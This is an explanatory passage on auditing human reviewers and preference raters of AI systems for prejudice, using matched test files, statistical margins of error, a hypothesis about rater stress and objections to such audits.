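Auditors can also go wrong by matching candidates on something the recruiter influenced. If the recruiter marks women down in interviews, comparing only men and women with the same interview mark would hide the prejudice. Unequal override rates can be justified. If the model underrates women, a good recruiter will overturn its rejections of women more often than its rejections of men.

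Test files avoid much of this uncertainty. The employer writes fictional applications in two versions that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, then randomly decides which version each recruiter sees. To test for prejudice this way, employers could adapt a method that airports already use to keep security staff alert. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they spotted them.

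Randomly varying the recommendation as well would show how advice affects decisions about each group. The table gives one recruiter's chances of shortlisting the same fictional candidate.

| Candidate's name | No advice | Model recommends | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| Woman's | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points | 15 points |

A favourable recommendation raises the man's chances by 15 points but the woman's by five. An unfavourable one lowers his chances by five points and hers by 15. This is selective adherence in the strict sense, and it is also amplification because advice triples the gap between their chances.

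If the employer knows how the people it hired performed, the auditor can check whether the overrides were sound. If the women a recruiter hired against the model's advice did much better than the men hired that way, the recruiter may have been holding women to a higher standard. The employer can't know how rejected candidates would have performed, so this check covers only part of the recruiter's decisions.

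The final report should give the gap for the model alone, the recruiters alone and the two together. Measuring the recruiters alone means withholding the model's recommendation in some cases. If the real model treats men and women equally, the three gaps in the example are zero, five and 15 points. An employer who knew only the last figure might waste money trying to repair a fair model.

Audits of real reviewers seem to have covered much less than this. The *TechDispatch* recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on a system, when they see its output, how well the interface works, and whether their training and workplace encourage them to question it. It gives the example of the Eticas Foundation's 2022 audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time.

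That figure suggests heavy reliance, but it doesn't show whether the officers were prejudiced, because the agreement rate can be high overall and still differ between groups.

### How many decisions are enough?

One reviewer's record is often too short to show prejudice. Suppose a model recommends 20 men and 20 equally qualified women to a recruiter each year, and the recruiter tends to reject 10% of the men and 20% of the women. On average, that is two men and four women a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

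The usual approximation for the margin of error is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and n is the number of people in each group. The table shows roughly where the measured gap would fall 95% of the time.

| Recommended candidates of each gender | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points against men to 32 points against women |
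| 200 | 3 to 17 points against women |
| 2,000 | 8 to 12 points against women |

The auditor needs about 200 candidates of each gender, or ten years of this recruiter's work, to have an 80% chance of detecting this prejudice at the usual 5% significance level. If the recruiter rejected 12% of women instead of 20%, the auditor would need about 3,800 of each.

Matched test files reduce the number of cases needed because the auditor doesn't have to allow for differences between candidates. Suppose the recruiter judges a male and a female version of each file, several months apart, and rejects only the woman in 12% of pairs and only the man in 2%. About 110 pairs would be enough to detect the difference, although that is still a lot of fictional applications for one person to read.

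Auditing many reviewers at once can also flag many of them wrongly. Suppose 20 of a firm's 200 recruiters are prejudiced, and the audit catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 16 prejudiced recruiters and nine unprejudiced ones, so more than a third of the flags will be wrong. The firm should therefore respond to a flag by collecting more evidence, perhaps with a new set of test files. Pooling the whole team's decisions would give a quicker answer, but opposite prejudices could cancel out and go unnoticed.

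### Auditing raters

Raters are easier to test than reviewers because they judge many short items, and nobody's job or loan depends directly on a single item. A developer could insert pairs like the two answers about bread, which differ only in dialect, and randomise which answer comes first. Lerner and colleagues used a similar design with paired comments.

If a rater picks the mainstream version in 60 out of 100 such pairs, the developer has some evidence that the rater prefers it. A rater who doesn't care about dialect would still produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

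Repeating some of the pairs a few weeks later helps separate firm preferences from carelessness. A rater who chooses almost at random, picking the mainstream answer 60% of the time, will make the same choice again in only 52% of pairs. Another rater might reach the same 60% because they object to the dialect in formal answers but like it in casual ones, and that rater would repeat nearly every choice.

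Neither test shows whether the preference came from the rater or from the developer's guidelines. The developer could find out by randomly assigning raters to two groups, one with guidelines that ask for formal English and one with guidelines that accept any dialect. If the preference disappears in the second group, the guidelines were probably responsible.

Developers should also record raters' backgrounds, so they can see whose judgements dominate the data and whose are missing. They should record working conditions too, including hours, breaks, pay, time spent on each item and recent exposure to distressing material.

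### When stress affects every rater

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have developed a framework for testing their hypothesis that stress can push many raters in the same direction. They call a lasting change in a rater's emotions or attention during the work a "rater state shift". When it affects the rater's recorded choices, they call it a "rater state confound". The effect on the average rating is

observed preference = usual preference + share of ratings made under strain × change in those ratings

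Suppose raters who aren't under strain choose an emotional answer over a practical one half the time. If 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises to 53%. This creates a reward gap of about 0.12. Training at β = 10, the stronger setting in the career-advice example, would multiply the odds of an emotional answer by about 3.3.

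Developers often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this could miss a decline in the raters' judgment. Two raters who each choose the emotional answer half the time, independently of each other, agree on 50% of comparisons. If stress raises both to 65%, they agree on 54.5%, so agreement rises slightly while the ratings get worse. Testing the reward model on new ratings from the same stressed people wouldn't expose the problem either.

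Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also provide less independent evidence than their numbers suggest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for this:

effective number of raters = number of raters ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample is only as informative as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the three-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure precisely. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real correlation among these raters.

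The hypothesis is untested, and most of what is publicly known about strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will increasingly favour answers that give immediate, unconditional reassurance and delay practical advice. Chatbots trained on those ratings should give such answers mainly when users mention trauma or loneliness, and much less when users ask neutral questions.

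One proposed test for this pattern would give models 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and cases where a model might either refuse to help or offer emotional support. A pilot would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training.

The pilot would only test whether the measurements work. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so the results couldn't show how stress affects human raters. To study that, researchers would need either companies' records of individual raters or controlled experiments, and deliberately putting raters under stress raises ethical problems.

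The framework is about emotional tone, but a similar audit could test whether strain makes raters more prejudiced. A developer could insert matched dialect pairs at the start and end of shifts, and before and after distressing tasks. If raters penalised the dialect more when they were tired, shorter shifts might help more than replacing the raters.

### Objections to auditing people

Reviewers who fear the results of an audit may stop using their judgement. The *TechDispatch* argues that reviewers can act freely only if they don't expect to suffer for overriding a system. It describes a Polish algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories from 2014 to 2019. Staff could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

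An employer can reduce the risk by auditing the gap between groups instead of counting overrides, telling staff that test files exist, and keeping the results out of pay decisions. Staff would still lose some privacy, but that is easier to justify when their decisions can take away someone's job or freedom.

Auditors could also blame staff for their managers' choices. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees approved notices without proper review because their targets were based on volume. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Auditors should therefore examine targets, instructions and workloads before they look for prejudiced individuals.

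Comparing groups usually requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. Because the law concerns AI systems, the change may not cover an audit of the people who review them. Test files with fictional applicants avoid much of this problem. For real cases, an outside body could hold the sensitive data and give the employer only the totals.

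Reviewers might also game an audit. A recruiter who rejects 10% of recommended men and 20% of recommended women could close the gap by rejecting 20% of the men as well, so auditors would also need to check the quality of decisions. Recruiters may also behave better when they recognise a test file. Test files should therefore look like real applications and arrive at unpredictable times, so that recruiters have to treat everyone fairly to be sure of passing.

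Audits could also discourage useful discretion. Allegheny County's staff did well because they were willing to reject faulty scores, and an audit that penalised every departure from the score would have made them less willing. A target for more overrides would be no better, since it would reward reviewers for changing sound recommendations. An unusual pattern is most useful as a reason to read the cases and the reviewer's explanations. This takes time, and some reviewers will probably still follow the score to be safe.

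Auditors have prejudices too, which can influence the result when they decide which cases count as similar. The *TechDispatch* discusses a proposal by Laux to build distrust into oversight through measures such as limited terms, decisions by several people, published test results and the right to challenge decisions in court. The same measures could apply to auditors. Auditors could also publish their method before seeing the data, and judge reviewers' written reasons without knowing the applicant's group. A second team could repeat the analysis from the same logs, so the result would not depend on trusting one auditor.
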